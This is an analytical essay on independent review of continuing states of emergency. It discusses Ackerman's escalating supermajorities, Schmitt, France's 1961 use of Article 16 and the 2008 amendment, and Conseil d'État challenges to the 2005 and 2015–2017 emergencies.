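# Independent review of whether an emergency still justifies extraordinary powers

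## What an independent reviewer of an emergency decides

A state of emergency lets a government use powers it does not legally have in ordinary times, such as ruling by decree or detaining people without trial. Governments have declared emergencies over war, insurrection, terrorism and epidemics, and some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have them order a halt to AI training on similar grounds. The case for such powers always includes a promise that they are temporary. Someone therefore has to judge when the danger has passed, and this is usually the person or body exercising the powers.

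People who hold emergency powers have reasons to find that the emergency continues, some of them compatible with good faith. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) observes that a governing party can campaign on an emergency by telling voters that patriots do not change leaders under attack. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004), a reply to Ackerman, points out that politicians are blamed more for an attack on their watch than for violating the rights of innocent people, which would influence even an entirely honest minister. Some dangers also have no clear end. A war between states ends with a surrender, an armistice or a treaty, but some group will always be seeking terrible weapons, so there will always be some reason to doubt that an emergency over terrorism should be lifted.

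One remedy is a fixed time limit. In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the consuls, the two chief magistrates, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave office after six months. According to Ackerman, Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries and none overstayed. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to ninety days, with a single extension of up to sixty. With a fixed limit, nobody has to decide whether the danger has passed, but the legal emergency ends even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law. The more common problem is that emergency powers outlast the danger. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, finds that constitutions regulate in detail who may declare an emergency and how, but leave the standards for renewing it open-ended.

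Independent review is a middle option between ending emergency powers on a fixed date and letting the power holder decide when the emergency is over. The reviewer is a court, committee or panel, separate from the power holder, that judges the emergency itself or the measures the government takes under it.

### Three questions about one emergency

A reviewer may have to decide whether an emergency existed when the government declared it, whether it still exists and still justifies the powers, or whether a particular act, such as a detention, was lawful and necessary. The second decision is called continuance review. The third is called review of measures, and it does not end the emergency.

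Rytter, in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, distinguishes reviewing the emergency situation from reviewing the measures taken in response, and finds judges more restrained about the situation. Whether an emergency continues is a question about the situation, but it is separate from whether the original declaration was justified. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, note that legislators can weigh the advantages and disadvantages of continuing an emergency without reconsidering whether the declaration was right. The evidence also differs. When the government declares an emergency, it has an event and a forecast. A year later, there is a record of arrests, any further attacks, and how officials used the powers. That record can be hard to interpret, because a quiet year may mean that the danger has passed or that the powers are containing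 it.

A court can strike down emergency measures without deciding whether the emergency itself is still justified. In an invented republic, parliament declares an emergency after a bombing and renews it every year. The declaration allows the police to hold suspects for sixty days without bringing them before a judge, to ban marches and to close newspapers. In the first year a detainee sues, the constitutional court rules that sixty days is too long, and the government cuts the period to fourteen. In the third year a trade union defeats the ban on marches, and ministers replace it with one that covers only the capital. In the sixth year the court reopens a newspaper. The government has lost every case and the bombers have been in prison since the second year, but the emergency is still in force. Each plaintiff challenged a particular measure, and nobody had the right to ask the court whether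 the danger remained, so after each defeat ministers could use the same declaration to impose a new measure.

Israel comes close to this pattern. It has been under a state of emergency since it was founded in 1948. A declaration lasts at most a year, but the Knesset, Israel's parliament, can renew it without limit by simple majority. Johnson writes that the Supreme Court has restricted the use of emergency regulations, but the state of emergency has continued.

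### Six features of a review

How much a reviewer can do depends on who appoints the reviewer, who may start a review, when it happens, what evidence the reviewer sees, what standard the reviewer applies, and what effect the ruling has.

A power holder who appoints the reviewer gives up little power. Ackerman proposes that the opposition hold most of the seats on legislative committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would also nominate three candidates for chair, and the legislative majority would choose the one it objects to least.

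A review starts with a referral. If only the government can make one, review depends on the party with the least interest in it. A detainee can usually go to court, but only to challenge the detention. The law might let opposition legislators, an ombudsman or the reviewer itself start a review of the emergency as a whole, or it might require every declaration to go to a court automatically.

The timing of a review determines which question the reviewer answers. A court that reviews an emergency only when it is declared does so when information is scarcest and public fear is highest, and it never has to decide whether the emergency has ended. Review at fixed intervals raises that question even if no one complains.

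The government holds most of the evidence. *The Aporia of Adjudicating Emergencies in Liberal Democracies* (Laur, 2024) recounts that the United States Supreme Court relied on inaccurate records when it deferred to the military in *Korematsu* (1944), the case on the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans. The executive had concealed information relevant to the threat. Federal judges who authorise secret surveillance warrants later complained that the government had given their court misleading or inaccurate information seventy-five times.

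A reviewer can decide afresh whether an emergency exists, or can ask only whether the government's view is arbitrary or indefensible, a test the government can pass even when its view is wrong. Rytter finds that courts generally apply the second, less demanding standard.

A review's effect can range from advice to a binding ruling. The power holder may ignore advice, at some political risk. The French president, for example, must consult the Constitutional Council under Article 16 of the constitution but need not follow its opinion. The effect also depends on the default rule, which determines what happens to the powers if the reviewer stays silent or cannot agree. Germany's "state of defence", its regime for armed attack, can continue until both houses of parliament vote to end it. In South Africa, an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. This difference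 matters a great deal because reviewers often stay silent. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the United States Congress to meet every six months to consider each declared emergency, but Cole reported in 2004 that Congress had never done so. If those emergencies had lapsed unless Congress extended them, the same inactivity would have ended all of them.

### Schmitt, and the reply that the decision can be divided

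The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt denied that any such arrangement could settle the matter. "Sovereign is he who decides on the state of exception", he wrote at the opening of *Political Theology* (1922). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains his reasoning. General legal rules often give no determinate answer in a particular case, so somebody must decide how they apply. Because the content of the rules does not settle who decides, Schmitt concluded that there must be an authority prior to the law. The argument fits emergencies well, since the people who draft a constitution cannot know in advance what danger it will have to survive, and somebody must decide whether a phrase such as "threat to the life of the nation" applies.

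The constitutional reply to Schmitt is that somebody must decide, but the same body need not make every decision. Rytter argues that no single organ of state can claim to be sovereign in a constitutional democracy, because parliament, government and courts each hold part of the power. An executive would be sovereign in Schmitt's sense only if it could freely decide whether an emergency existed, how long it lasted and what to do about it. A constitution can let the government declare an emergency, require the legislature's approval to renew it, and leave judges to review the measures. Each body must still exercise judgement because, as Schmitt pointed out, the rules are indeterminate, but it does not follow that one authority must stand above the law.

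Dividing the decision cannot rule out that the power holder will simply disobey, but it can make disobedience obvious and therefore riskier for the power holder.

### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

If the decision is shared, Ackerman would give legislators the larger share. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he expected terrorism to recur and feared that each attack would add more permanent restrictions. He argues that judges defer to the government during a crisis and repair the law over the following decades, which works only if crises are rare. *Korematsu* is his chief example of this cycle. He instead proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which the emergency lapses unless the legislature renews it, with a larger vote required for each renewal.

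| Period | Vote needed to continue | Votes that block renewal in a chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week (two if the legislature is not sitting) | None; the executive acts alone | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later extension | 80% | 21 |

The government could not avoid the rising vote threshold by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day, because the threshold for a new declaration would fall gradually, on the same timetable by which it rose. It also could not withhold facts from the minority, because opposition-led committees would have immediate access to all documents and would report to the legislature before each vote. Ackerman expects the prospect of votes that are harder to win to make the executive more moderate from the start.

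The escalator makes the powers depend on how many legislators still believe in the danger, rather than on a finding that it is over, and it resolves doubt in favour of ending the powers. Cole objects that a rule letting 21 per cent of a legislature end the powers makes sense only if emergencies are short, and he sees no ground for assuming that terrorist threats will be. Tribe and Gudridge doubt that repeated votes will produce calm deliberation. Research on group decisions suggests that people suppress their doubts when opinion runs against them, and that like-minded groups drift towards extremes. Tribe and Gudridge also expect politicians to call more events emergencies, because after an attack that killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few would want to tell the families that it was not one.

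Ackerman's scheme also depends on the strength of the opposition. South Africa already requires a 60 per cent vote for every extension after the first, but Ackerman concedes that this may do little to restrain a dominant party. The African National Congress, for example, won 266 of 400 seats in 1999. The higher majorities he proposes for later extensions would restrain a party of that size, but not one whose opposition holds only a tenth of the seats or votes for extensions out of fear.

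Vermeule (2006) argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own prescription, because politicians who exploit panic are unlikely to pass a law that would stop them. Ackerman's answer is to legislate in a period of calm. Cole adds that Congress has usually been worse than the courts in a crisis, and that it repeatedly voted money for the camps that held Japanese Americans. That record is evidence against relying on majorities more than against the escalator, which lets a stubborn minority block a renewal. Ackerman cites a civil liberties scorecard for the Congress of 2001 and 2002, on which 115 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives took the libertarian side on at least 80 per cent of the issues. At the escalator's top step, 88 votes would have been enough to stop a renewal.

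### Whether judges can assess an emergency

Cole favors courts because they go on hearing cases after the fear has passed, and so have hindsight. They also decide on particular facts and give reasons, which limit what a government can do in the next crisis. And they must hear anyone who claims an injury, including prisoners whom no politician will help. Eleven of Cole's own clients went free because judges rejected claims that national security required their detention on secret evidence. Nearly all of this supports review of measures. On duration, Cole concedes that the escalator might work, and that a finding that an emergency continues depends so heavily on its own facts that it sets little precedent, whoever makes it.

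Doubts about judicial competence usually concern courts' ability to judge the situation more than their ability to judge the measures. Rytter lists four grounds for restraint: the stakes are high, action is urgent, protecting the population is the government's first responsibility, and the executive knows more. Urgency is a strong reason to leave a declaration alone in its first week but a poor one by its third year. Even at the start, urgency is a weaker reason than it seems, because courts can have fast procedures; Laur cites one in which France's Council of State must rule within 48 hours. Ackerman would keep judges from reviewing the initial declaration in all but egregious cases, but allows that their scrutiny of detentions might grow stricter after the first two months.

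The government's advantage in knowledge lasts longer because intelligence stays secret. But part of the question does not depend on intelligence. When Britain's highest court considered the threat from al-Qaeda in 2004, Lord Bingham called the existence of an emergency "a pre-eminently political judgment" that involved predicting what people around the world might do. He would not call such a prediction unreasonable merely because the feared event never happened. Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to reject the emergency outright. He accepted that terrorists could kill and destroy, but held that they did not threaten the nation's institutions or its existence as a community. His view concerned the meaning of "emergency", which judges are as well placed as ministers to interpret. Even Baroness Hale, who deferred to the government, said that a court must speak up when there is patently no emergency.

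Judges also lack an electoral mandate. Laur answers that their independence from voters makes them suited to protecting unpopular minorities. But when she compared the European Court of Human Rights, France's Constitutional Council and Council of State, and the United States Supreme Court, she found that all four shared systematic weaknesses in restraining emergency powers, in both terrorism and Covid-19 cases.

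A rule that ends an emergency by default unless it is renewed can give judges an easier task. If renewal requires 80 votes and the government gets only 75, the emergency is over, and a court can establish this by counting votes, without assessing the danger. Ackerman would have courts immediately begin hearing habeas corpus petitions, through which prisoners make the state justify their detention. Every official holding a prisoner would then have to choose between the president and the constitution. Such a ruling is effective only if those in power obey it. In 1861 Chief Justice Taney held that President Lincoln had acted illegally by suspending habeas corpus on his own authority, but Cole recalls that Lincoln ignored him.

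## France: the Constitutional Council and Article 16

In 2008 France amended its constitution to add continuance review for Article 16, its widest emergency power. Article 16 lets the president take whatever measures a crisis requires, including ones that normally need an act of Parliament. The Constitutional Council, whose nine appointed members mostly check statutes against the constitution, is responsible for the review. It has never carried one out, because the only president to have used Article 16 is Charles de Gaulle, in 1961. His use of it was the main reason for the amendment, and it is documented well enough to work out how the 2008 rules would have applied day by day.

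### What Article 16 allows

The *Constitution du 4 octobre 1958* (1958) sets two conditions for using Article 16, both of which must hold. There must be a serious and immediate threat to the institutions of the Republic, the independence of the nation, its territory or its ability to carry out its international commitments. The regular functioning of the constitutional public authorities, such as the government and Parliament, must also have been interrupted. The second condition is harder to meet, because ministers and legislators can go on working while the country is under serious attack. *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française* (Chevallier, 1962), a legal study written just after de Gaulle gave up the powers, argues that a long conventional war would not automatically justify Article 16, but that widespread civil disobedience might eventually do so.

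Before invoking Article 16, the president must formally consult the prime minister, the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate, and the Constitutional Council. He must also inform the nation in a message. Unlike most presidential acts, the decision does not need the prime minister's countersignature. The measures must aim to let the public authorities resume their work as soon as possible, and the president must consult the Council about them. Parliament sits as of right, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while he holds the powers.

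*Ordinance No. 58-1067 Constituting An Institutional Act On The Constitutional Council* (1958) requires the Council to meet immediately and publish a reasoned opinion on whether the conditions hold. The Council also gives an opinion on the measures but does not have to publish it. These provisions did not cover the end of the emergency. The 1958 text set no time limit and left the president to decide when the conditions had ceased to hold.

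### The putsch and the five months after it

De Gaulle had accepted that Algeria, then under French rule, should decide its own future, but part of the army refused to accept this. During the night of 21 to 22 April 1961, officers led by four retired generals seized power in Algiers. The government declared a state of emergency under an ordinary statute, and de Gaulle wrote to the Council to consult it about invoking Article 16.

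The Conseil constitutionnel's reply, *Avis du 23 avril 1961* (1961), found that the rebels had usurped the authority of the state, issued measures that only Parliament and the government could take, and imprisoned the highest civil and military authorities in Algeria. They were also holding a member of the government and openly meant to take power in the whole country. The Council concluded that the conditions for Article 16 were met.

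In doing so, the Council loosened the second condition, as Chevallier noticed. The constitution requires that the functioning of the public authorities be interrupted, but the Council found only that they could not function "in a regular manner". It could have kept to the text by finding that their functioning was interrupted in Algeria. Chevallier is almost certain that it chose the wider wording deliberately. The Association Henri Capitant's *Le constitutionnalisme français* (2022) makes a different criticism, that the consultation revealed the Council's embarrassment more than its usefulness, because the members debated how critical the facts were and said little about the law. This seems a little unfair, since the Council must say under the ordinance whether the conditions hold, and it cannot do that without looking at the facts.

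De Gaulle invoked Article 16 that evening and issued four decisions the next day. They prolonged the state of emergency indefinitely, extended internment without trial to people who took part in or encouraged subversion, provided for disciplining officials and soldiers, and raised the normal limit on police custody from five days to fifteen. Within two weeks he had also created two special military courts and a power to ban publications that supported subversion.

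The putsch collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers until 29 September. Parliament's spring session had ended in July, but Article 16 still entitled it to sit, and in late August its members decided to meet to discuss agriculture. De Gaulle replied that they could talk but not legislate. On 12 September, 72 deputies filed a motion of censure against the government. The president of the Assembly, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, asked the Constitutional Council whether the motion was admissible. On 14 September the Council declared that it had no jurisdiction to answer, because the constitution listed the questions it could decide and neither Article 16 nor any other provision included this one. Chaban-Delmas then ruled the motion out, relying on de Gaulle's own statements about what Parliament could do. He also argued that the two sides had to stay in balance, so the Assembly should not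 be able to bring down the government outside its normal sessions while the president was barred from dissolving it, even though that bar was meant to protect the Assembly.

De Gaulle gave up the powers four days before the autumn session was due to open, explaining in a broadcast that the alarm seemed to have faded for the moment. Chevallier, who is generally sympathetic, found no precise reason in de Gaulle's statements for ending the powers on 30 September rather than a month earlier or later, and suspected that the unrest in Parliament had influenced him. Chevallier thought the powers had lasted abnormally long, since nothing had prevented the public authorities from functioning normally once the rebels surrendered, but he held that de Gaulle had broken no legal duty. Article 5 makes the president the guardian of the constitution, and Chevallier inferred that only the president could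 interpret Article 16. That made the president "judge and party" in the matter, so the main safeguard was the integrity of the man in office.

In de Gaulle's favor, all sixteen of his general decisions under Article 16 dealt with the consequences of the putsch, and he did not legislate on related subjects such as the government of Algeria. Terrorist attacks had also continued, and one had nearly killed him. But his last decision kept several measures in force after his Article 16 powers ended: the state of emergency, the internment rules, the ban on publications and the special criminal procedure until 15 July 1962, and the military courts until Parliament set a date. Chevallier accepted this for the courts, which had cases to finish. He condemned it for the internment rules, the publication ban and the criminal procedure, because they removed ordinary legal protections and the government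 should have asked Parliament to enact them.

### *Rubin de Servens*

The people subject to these measures could not get a court to rule on the emergency either. A group of them challenged the decision of 3 May 1961 that set up one of the military courts. On 2 March 1962 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, dismissed their case, *Rubin de Servens*, for lack of jurisdiction. *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration* (Guillaumin, 2025) reproduces the judgment, which treats the decision to invoke Article 16 as an "act of government", a category of political acts that the court does not review. The court therefore could not examine whether the decision was legal or how long it remained in force.

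Having ruled out review of whether Article 16 should remain in force, the court turned to the measure itself. It held that while Article 16 applied, the president exercised legislative power over the subjects that Article 34 of the constitution reserves for statute, and regulatory power over the rest. Creating a court and setting its procedure are matters for statute, so the president's decision was a legislative act that an administrative court could not review. On this reasoning, regulatory measures remained open to review. But Article 34 covers civil liberties, criminal procedure and new courts, so the measures most dangerous to individuals escaped review.

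The result depended on the measure's legal basis, regardless of its severity. Seven months later, the Conseil d'État accepted a challenge to another military court, which de Gaulle had created by an ordinance of June 1962. The judgment, published by Revue générale du droit, held that the ordinance remained an administrative act because it rested on a statute of April 1962, even though it dealt with matters normally reserved for legislation.

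### How the review entered the constitution

Two official committees later responded to the length of the 1961 emergency. The first, led by the law professor Georges Vedel, reported in 1993. Its report, hosted by the public information service Vie publique, proposed no change to the president's powers or the conditions for using them, but called it indispensable to specify how the powers end. The president would normally ask the Constitutional Council to find that the conditions no longer held. If he kept the powers too long, the presidents of the two houses of parliament could make the request jointly. The committee required both to agree because it expected them to do so only in a particularly grave situation, which would prevent requests made for party advantage. The Council would also set the date on which each measure ceased to apply, which would have dealt with measures like those that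 survived into 1962.

The second committee, chaired by the former prime minister Édouard Balladur, reported in 2007. It did not see enough reason to abolish Article 16, given the variety of threats in an age of global terrorism. In its report, also on Vie publique, the committee said the main criticism of the article was that the 1961 emergency had lasted too long. It proposed letting sixty deputies or sixty senators ask the Council after thirty days whether the conditions still held, and requiring the Council to examine the question after sixty days without being asked.

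Others wanted to repeal Article 16. When the Senate debated the amendment on 20 June 2008, three groups of senators, including Nicole Borvo Cohen-Seat and the communist group, tabled identical one-sentence amendments to repeal the article (Sénat, 2008). The Senate rejected all three in a recorded vote. The events of 1961 lend some support to the case for repeal. The government had declared the statutory state of emergency before de Gaulle invoked Article 16, and Chevallier observed that it used ordinary legal powers where it could. Apart from the special courts and the changes to criminal procedure, it is not obvious how much of the response to the putsch needed more than these powers.

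The amendment closely follows the Balladur proposal, except that the president of either house can also make a referral and the Council's opinion must be public.

1. For the first thirty days nobody can ask the Council whether the emergency continues. It gives its opinion on the initial decision and on the measures, as before.
2. After thirty days, the president of the National Assembly, the president of the Senate, sixty deputies or sixty senators can ask the Council whether the original conditions still hold. It must answer as quickly as possible in a public opinion.
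3. After sixty days the Council must examine the same question even if nobody has asked.
4. From then on it can do so again at any time.

Legislators also need sixty signatures to refer a statute to the Council. Sixty is about a tenth of the National Assembly (at most 577 members) and about a sixth of the Senate (at most 348), so an opposition that could never outvote the president's supporters can still start a review. If nobody does, perhaps because legislators fear seeming disloyal in a crisis, the automatic examination still takes place. The Balladur committee did not explain why it chose sixty days over forty-five or ninety.

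### The 2008 timetable applied to 1961

In the table, 23 April 1961, when de Gaulle's decision took effect, counts as day 1.

| Day | Date in 1961 | What happened | What the 2008 rules would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 April | The Council gives its opinion; de Gaulle invokes Article 16 | Nothing |
| 3 | 25 April | Parliament meets for its spring session | Nothing |
| 12 | 4 May | De Gaulle issues the tenth of his sixteen general decisions | Nothing |
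| 31 | 23 May | The powers continue | Either house's president, 60 deputies or 60 senators can make a referral |
| 56 | 17 June | De Gaulle issues the fourteenth decision | Referral still possible |
| 61 | 22 June | The powers continue | The Council must examine whether the conditions hold |
| 143 | 12 September | 72 deputies file a motion of censure | The same deputies could make a referral |
| 145 | 14 September | The Council declines to rule on the motion | The Council could examine the emergency on its own initiative |
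| 160 | 29 September | De Gaulle ends the powers | |

The compulsory examination would have come in June, 99 days before de Gaulle gave up the powers. By then the rebels had surrendered and Parliament had been in ordinary session for two months. If the Council had applied the words of the constitution, it would have struggled to find that the public authorities had stopped functioning. But in April it had required only that they be unable to function regularly. Chevallier thought this looser test, combined with the continuing terrorism, might have given de Gaulle a ground for keeping the powers, and the Council could have relied on the same ground.

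Even an adverse opinion would have come after most of de Gaulle's general decisions. He issued ten of the sixteen in the first twelve days, when nobody could have made a referral, and four more before the compulsory examination would have taken place. Of the remaining two, one extended a deadline for removing police officers and the other kept earlier measures in force into 1962. A review in June could have made a difference to that last decision. If de Gaulle had given up the powers that month, while Parliament was sitting, the government could have put those measures to it as bills. But the 2008 amendment does not stop a president from prolonging measures as he gives up the powers, because it did not adopt the Vedel committee's proposal that the Council set an end date for each one.

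The 72 deputies who signed the censure motion outnumbered the sixty needed for a referral. Some of them might not have signed a referral, because they could want to bring down the government without believing that the emergency was over. But if sixty had signed, the Council could not have refused to answer as it did on 14 September.

### If the president ignores the opinion

The Council's opinion does not bind the president. If the Council finds that the conditions no longer hold and the president disagrees, the powers continue. English readers could easily miss this because the translation in Constitute's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)* (1958) has the Council "make its decision publicly", whereas the French text uses "avis public", meaning an opinion issued publicly. The Vedel draft would have required the Council to make a formal finding and fix the dates on which measures lapsed, but Parliament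 could have gone to the Council only if the presidents of both houses agreed. Compared with that draft, the 2008 amendment makes a review much easier to start but gives its result much less force.

It is also unclear whether a court would intervene. *Rubin de Servens* bars the Conseil d'État from reviewing how long Article 16 applies, and the amendment did not give any court that power. A judge might treat an adverse opinion as a reason to reconsider the 1962 ruling, but the text does not require this.

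The remaining sanction is removal from office. The Balladur committee pointed out that Parliament, which sits as of right during the emergency, can remove the president under Article 68 for a breach of duty "manifestly incompatible with the exercise of his mandate". Keeping emergency powers after the Council had publicly found no basis for them could be such a breach. Sixty deputies can obtain the Council's opinion, but removing a president who disregards it takes several hundred legislators. Two-thirds of the members of each house must vote to begin the proceedings, and two-thirds of all members of Parliament, sitting together as the High Court, must vote to complete them.

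Chevallier wrote in 1962 that it would be "morally and politically impossible" for a president to defy an unfavourable published opinion, even though the law did not prevent it. He therefore regretted that the Council's opinions on particular measures stayed secret. He was discussing the opinion given before a president invokes Article 16, but his argument applies at least as well to one given two months later, when the public is calmer. The argument assumes that people regard the Council as impartial and that they can hear about the opinion and discuss it freely, which a president with power to ban publications could make difficult.

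### Who sits on the Council

According to Article 56, reproduced in *Constitution du 4 octobre 1958 (extraits)* (1958), the Council's nine members serve for nine years and cannot be reappointed. The head of state chooses three, the presiding officers of the two houses of Parliament choose three each, and a third of the members are replaced every three years. Former presidents of the Republic are members for life, which the Vedel committee wanted to end. Members need no legal training. The Council's activity report on Vie publique (2016) states that any citizen with civil and political rights is eligible, though in practice those chosen usually have a reputation in law or politics.

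Some of these rules protect independence. Members cannot be reappointed, so they have no need to please anyone to win a second term, and they may not hold elected office, sit in the government or practise a profession. Chevallier answered critics of the appointment system by noting that the executive picks only one member in three. His answer is weaker when the president's party controls both houses, because the same political camp makes all the appointments. Laur, in her comparison of four courts, describes the Council as protecting an overgrown executive against an already docile parliament.

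The president of the Republic also chooses which member presides over the Council. Since 2008 parliamentary committees have been able to block his nominees, but only with three-fifths of the votes cast in the two houses' committees combined. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron nominated Richard Ferrand, a close political ally and former president of the National Assembly, to preside. Critics objected to his ties to Macron and his lack of legal experience. Most of the committee members who voted opposed him, but they fell narrowly short of three-fifths, and he took office. A nominee whom the opposition had helped to choose, as Ackerman proposes for the chairs of oversight committees, would have been less open to that criticism.

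The dispute does not show that the Council would side with a president of the Republic in an emergency, and the Council's own president has only one vote among at least nine, plus a casting vote in a tie. But the Council's opinion has no legal force, so its influence depends on the Council's reputation, and a president of the Republic who wanted to keep his powers would probably welcome a favourable opinion even if much of the public distrusted it. Under the ordinance, the Council's president also summons its meetings, which matters after the sixtieth day. The constitution requires an examination at sixty days, but if legislators make no further referral, any later one depends on the Council's own initiative, and so partly on a person chosen by the holder of the emergency powers.

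## France: requests to the Conseil d'État to end a state of emergency

After the riots of 2005 and the Paris attacks of 2015, the French government relied on a statute of 3 April 1955, which creates a more limited "state of emergency", rather than on Article 16. Both times, citizens asked the Conseil d'État to make the president end the emergency, and the court refused. In the second case, however, it held that it could review the president's choice to let the emergency continue, which it had declined to do for Article 16 in *Rubin de Servens*.

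### The 1955 statute

Parliament passed the statute as the conflict in Algeria was turning into an insurrection. Governments applied it three times over Algeria and once, in the 1980s, over a separatist conflict in New Caledonia. *The State of Emergency in France* (Hennette-Vauchez, 2018) describes the 2005 riots as a turning point because they did not threaten the unity or territory of the Republic.

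| | Article 16 | 1955 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Serious threat to the nation, and interrupted public authorities | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or a public calamity |
| Who declares it | The president, after consultations | The president, by decree in the council of ministers |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Twelve days, unless Parliament extends it by statute |
| Powers | Whatever the crisis requires | A list, including house arrest, searches and bans on meetings |
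| Review of the declaration | Advisory opinion of the Constitutional Council | The Conseil d'État, until Parliament extends the emergency |

Under the 1955 statute, then, an emergency ends by default. Laur describes a case decided on a similar rule in the statute, which ended an emergency fifteen days after a dissolution of the National Assembly. In 1962 officials confiscated a newspaper under the statute after the emergency had lapsed in this way. The Conseil d'État found the confiscation illegal, but not until 1969.

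Once Parliament votes for an extension, the emergency runs to the date set in the extension statute unless the president ends it earlier by decree. The applicants in 2005 and 2016 asked the Conseil d'État to make the president use that power.

### The urgent procedure

The applicants relied on the *référé-liberté*, an urgent procedure that dates from a reform in 2000. Under its terms, quoted by the Conseil d'État (2015) in a ruling on house arrest, a judge can order any measure needed to protect a fundamental freedom from a "serious and manifestly illegal" infringement by a public authority. The matter must be urgent, and the judge must rule within 48 hours. A related procedure, the *référé-suspension*, lets the judge suspend an administrative decision until a full hearing if there is serious doubt about its legality.

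Individuals and associations can use these procedures without a referral by sixty legislators, but they must show that the emergency affects them. In November 2005 the judge rejected an application from a man who lived in French Polynesia, where there had been no riots, and fined him €1,000 when he applied again.

### The riots of 2005

The riots began on 27 October 2005, after two teenagers died while police were chasing them. On 8 November the cabinet declared a state of emergency, which allowed the authorities to impose curfews, search for weapons and put suspects under house arrest, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *France Imposes a State of Emergency to Quell Riots*.

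Frédéric Rolin, a law professor, asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the declaration. On 14 November the judge refused, holding that the president had wide discretion to declare an emergency and that there was no serious doubt about the decree's legality. Four days later Parliament extended the emergency for three months from 21 November. Three deputies had proposed an amendment to repeal the 1955 statute (Assemblée nationale, 2005). According to an Assemblée nationale report on the bill, exceptions to ordinary law should last only until order was durably restored. The extension was therefore short, and the president could end it early.

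The rioting lasted about three weeks. Rolin led a second challenge, officially called *Allouache and others*, when the streets were calmer but the emergency was still in force. The judge rejected it on 9 December. Accounts of the ruling differ. According to a commentary in the Revue générale du droit, *Suspendre ou ne pas suspendre l'état d'urgence, telle est la question* (2016), the judge found the request inadmissible because urgent proceedings were for provisional measures and ending an emergency would be final. A survey of recent case law edited by Boiteau (2006), in *Droit administratif*, instead groups *Allouache* with the November rulings, in which the judge accepted the president's assessment. Its summary is that necessity makes law. It notes that the violence had worsened continuously since 27 October and had spread to several hundred municipalities. These were good reasons to declare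 an emergency in early November, but they are weak evidence that France still needed one in December. Neither account reports a finding that the danger persisted.

The government ended the emergency by decree on 3 January 2006, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. The Week reported in *Calm is restored* that President Jacques Chirac credited the mobilisation of the public forces with restoring calm.

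In March 2006 the full court ruled on whether the original decree had been legal. It held that Parliament had ratified the decree by extending the emergency with the same powers, so nobody could challenge it any longer. A court can therefore review a declaration only in the few days before Parliament votes, a period of less than a week in 2015.

### The request of January 2016

On 13 November 2015 terrorists attacked the Bataclan concert hall, the Stade de France and other places in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared an emergency that night, and Parliament extended it for three months from 26 November. In January 2016 the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights association, asked the Conseil d'État to suspend all or part of the emergency. Failing that, it asked the court to order the president to end the emergency, or at least to reconsider whether it was still needed.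 The association argued that the imminent danger had passed and that the measures had achieved their purpose. A group of 450 academics, a magistrates' union and a police union supported the request.

The law had become somewhat more favourable to such a request since 2005. In 2007 the Conseil d'État had accepted that a judge in a *référé-liberté* could exceptionally order a final measure if nothing else would end the infringement. The president of the court's litigation section heard the case himself and ruled on 27 January. His order, which the Revue générale du droit reproduces, rejected the first request because suspending the emergency would mean suspending the statute that had extended it, which an administrative judge cannot do. The applicants could challenge the statute only through a "priority question of constitutionality" (QPC), which a court refers to the Constitutional Council.

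The other two requests concerned the president's power to end the emergency early. The extension statute contained no rule on when he had to use this power, and the judge accepted that the president had wide discretion. But the judge reasoned that under the rule of law the effects of exceptional powers are limited in time and space, so the president's decision could not be wholly exempt from review. In principle, then, a court could review whether the emergency was still justified.

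The judge then found that the danger had "not disappeared". Further attacks had taken place in France and abroad, though on a smaller scale, and the authorities had foiled several attempts. French forces were also attacking the bases from which terrorists organised operations. Officials were using the emergency powers less than in November, but these had produced significant results and still helped to prevent attacks. The judge concluded that the president had not committed a serious and manifestly illegal infringement of a fundamental freedom by keeping the emergency in force.

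Some of this evidence was weak. *Suspendre ou ne pas suspendre l'état d'urgence, telle est la question* criticises the judge for not explaining how attacks abroad affected the situation in France. The interior minister's written defence had cited attacks in Mali, Indonesia and Burkina Faso. The minister also cited an attempted attack on a Brussels to Paris train, which had happened three months before the emergency began. If the military operations can justify an emergency, France could have one permanently, because it has had troops abroad continuously since 1945. About 9,730 were deployed in January 2016, fewer than in the division it sent to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991.

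The legal test also favoured the president. The applicants had to show that his decision was manifestly illegal, although the law gave him wide discretion, much as the European Court of Human Rights leaves governments a margin of appreciation. In practice they would have had to prove that the danger had obviously gone, while the government held most of the intelligence. An order to reconsider would have been a milder remedy. According to the commentary, it was a good option for a court that did not want to take responsibility for ending an emergency, because the court could still require the president to reassess the current facts.

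On 2 February 2016, six days after the ruling, the Conseil d'État gave an opinion on extending the emergency, this time as the government's legal adviser. Its report on 2015 lists this opinion and an earlier one on extension, dated 17 November 2015. Hennette-Vauchez found that before every extension the Conseil d'État advised that the conditions were still met, relying on information from the government. Legislators then relied on its opinion. Parliament and the Conseil d'État each appeared to check the government's assessment, but neither had much evidence from any other source.

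### Six extensions

Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Legislators never shortened an extension the government requested, and once they granted six months when it had asked for three. Sixty deputies or senators could have referred any of the extension statutes to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, but none did. In November 2015 Prime Minister Manuel Valls had urged them not to, arguing that the stakes were too high for legal games.

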